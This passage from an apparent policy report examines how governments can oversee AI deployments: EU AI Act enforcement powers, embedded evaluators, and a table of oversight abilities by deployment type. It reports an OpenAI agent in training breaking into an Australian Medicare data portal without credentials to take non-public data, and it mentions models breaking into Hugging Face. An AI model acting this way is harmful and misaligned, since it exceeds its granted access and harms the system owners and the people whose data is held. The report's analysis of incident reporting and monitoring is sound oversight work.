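The survey suggests that people break many of the bans, but it is weak evidence that they are moving to unmonitored models. The 69 percent includes cases that were only suspected, and developers monitor public tools such as ChatGPT. A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a private account hides it from the hospital but not from OpenAI. To escape monitoring entirely, the doctor would have to run a downloaded model, which programs such as Ollama make possible on an ordinary computer. It is unclear how many doctors would do this because their hospital lacks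 the latest Claude. Most European hospitals could also offer them a supervised alternative, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon both run in Europe.

### The AI Act's reach over foreign developers

The EU can oversee a developer that runs no servers in Europe. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that supply models to the European market, so it applies to Anthropic even though Anthropic's own API offers no European inference. The Act generally requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but it doesn't require local servers.

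The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four:

- Article 91: demand documents and information
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, if necessary, demand access to it
- Article 93: order the developer to take corrective measures
- Article 101: impose fines

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act cover inspection, and Article 93 lets the Commission stop a deployment. Article 92 allows evaluation through an API, so officials in Brussels can test a model running on GPUs in Virginia. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can do this before the model's release.

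The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to several developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

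A recall would be much harder to enforce than a request for information, which is the mildest of the four powers. If a developer with no machines in Europe ignored a recall order, the Commission would have nothing to seize, but it could threaten the company's European revenue and its customers' access. That threat works because the European market is large. A small country with the same law would have less leverage, and might gain more from having the company's machines and staff within reach of its courts.

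Legal authority also does not guarantee that officials learn what is happening. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. The Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet enforce that duty. It has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on these models, and for reports from whistleblowers.

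The Act is better suited to overseeing foreign developers than local users of open-weight models. Its strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold, by the estimate in the section on national programmes. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes very little computation, so a ministry that removed them from an open-weight model might take on no new duties.

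National authorities would have to fill that gap, and many are behind schedule. According to 高, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The EU's supervision of developers, which does not depend on where a model runs, is therefore ahead of its supervision of local uses.

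### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators now work where the models are made. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

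These evaluators can learn about the companies' unreleased models, which no residency rule for customers' data would reveal. They may also hear about incidents during training. But they see little of how most people use the models. A METR evaluator at Anthropic will not see what a ministry does with an air-gapped model, or whether a European cloud operator has switched off a filter.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners usually work for the state and have legal powers. METR's staff depend on Anthropic's agreement and cannot order it to stop anything. The Australian and German governments can read what the evaluators publish but have no right to tell them what to investigate. Governments could change this by sending their own examiners or giving the evaluators' access a legal basis.

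### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent turned to the statistics portal run by Services Australia. Without a password, it got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

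Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal model in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
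| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

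Local servers would have made little difference. A rule that kept Australians' prompts in Australia would not have applied, because no Australian customer was using the agent. Services Australia already controlled the server that the agent entered, yet its staff apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to them. If OpenAI had been training the model in Sydney, Australian officials could have demanded the logs. But they would have needed a reason to look, and OpenAI itself took almost eight weeks to find the incident.

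A duty to report would have helped more, though it would have shortened only part of the delay. The GDPR requires breaches of personal data to be reported within 72 hours of discovery. If Australia had set the same deadline and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A fixed deadline would also have kept OpenAI from deciding for itself when to report. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

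The government also lost time after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. A law naming an official recipient with staff on duty around the clock could have saved several of those days.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so a reporting deadline could not have shortened that period. Detecting it sooner would have required the company to monitor its own training more closely. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff can stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents. An embedded evaluator might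 have pressed OpenAI to tell Australia in August, but OpenAI did not reach agreements with its evaluators until November.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). But the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

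Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws due from 2027 may combine mandatory breach reporting with stricter oversight of data centers. Of these two measures, only mandatory reporting would have led OpenAI to disclose the breach sooner, though Australia may have other good reasons to regulate its data centers.

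### The four abilities by type of deployment

The table is written from the perspective of a government whose hospitals or ministries use a foreign developer's model on its territory. The entries apply when a local company runs the sovereign cloud and the open-weight model is on the user's own server. They are judgments based on how each arrangement works, not measured results.

| Ability | Regional endpoint | Sovereign cloud | Air-gapped system | Open-weight model |
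|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know which models run where | Good, from the provider's lists, but the location is hard to verify | Good, because the operator has to answer local orders | Good for the agency that owns it, poor for everyone else | Poor, unless users have to register |
| Inspect models and records | Model through the API, but some records may be abroad | Records in the country, but parameters only if the developer agrees | Records on site and possibly secret, parameters probably encrypted | Parameters open to anyone, and logs if the user keeps them |
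| Detect misuse and incidents | The provider can search across customers, with gaps where it keeps no logs | The operator can monitor, but the developer sees less | Only the agency's own staff | Only the user |
| Stop a deployment | The provider can do it at once, by its own choice or on a government's order | The operator can do it on a local order, and the developer can withhold new versions | The agency can do it, and the developer only when a license expires | Authorities can shut down a server they find, but cannot recall other copies |
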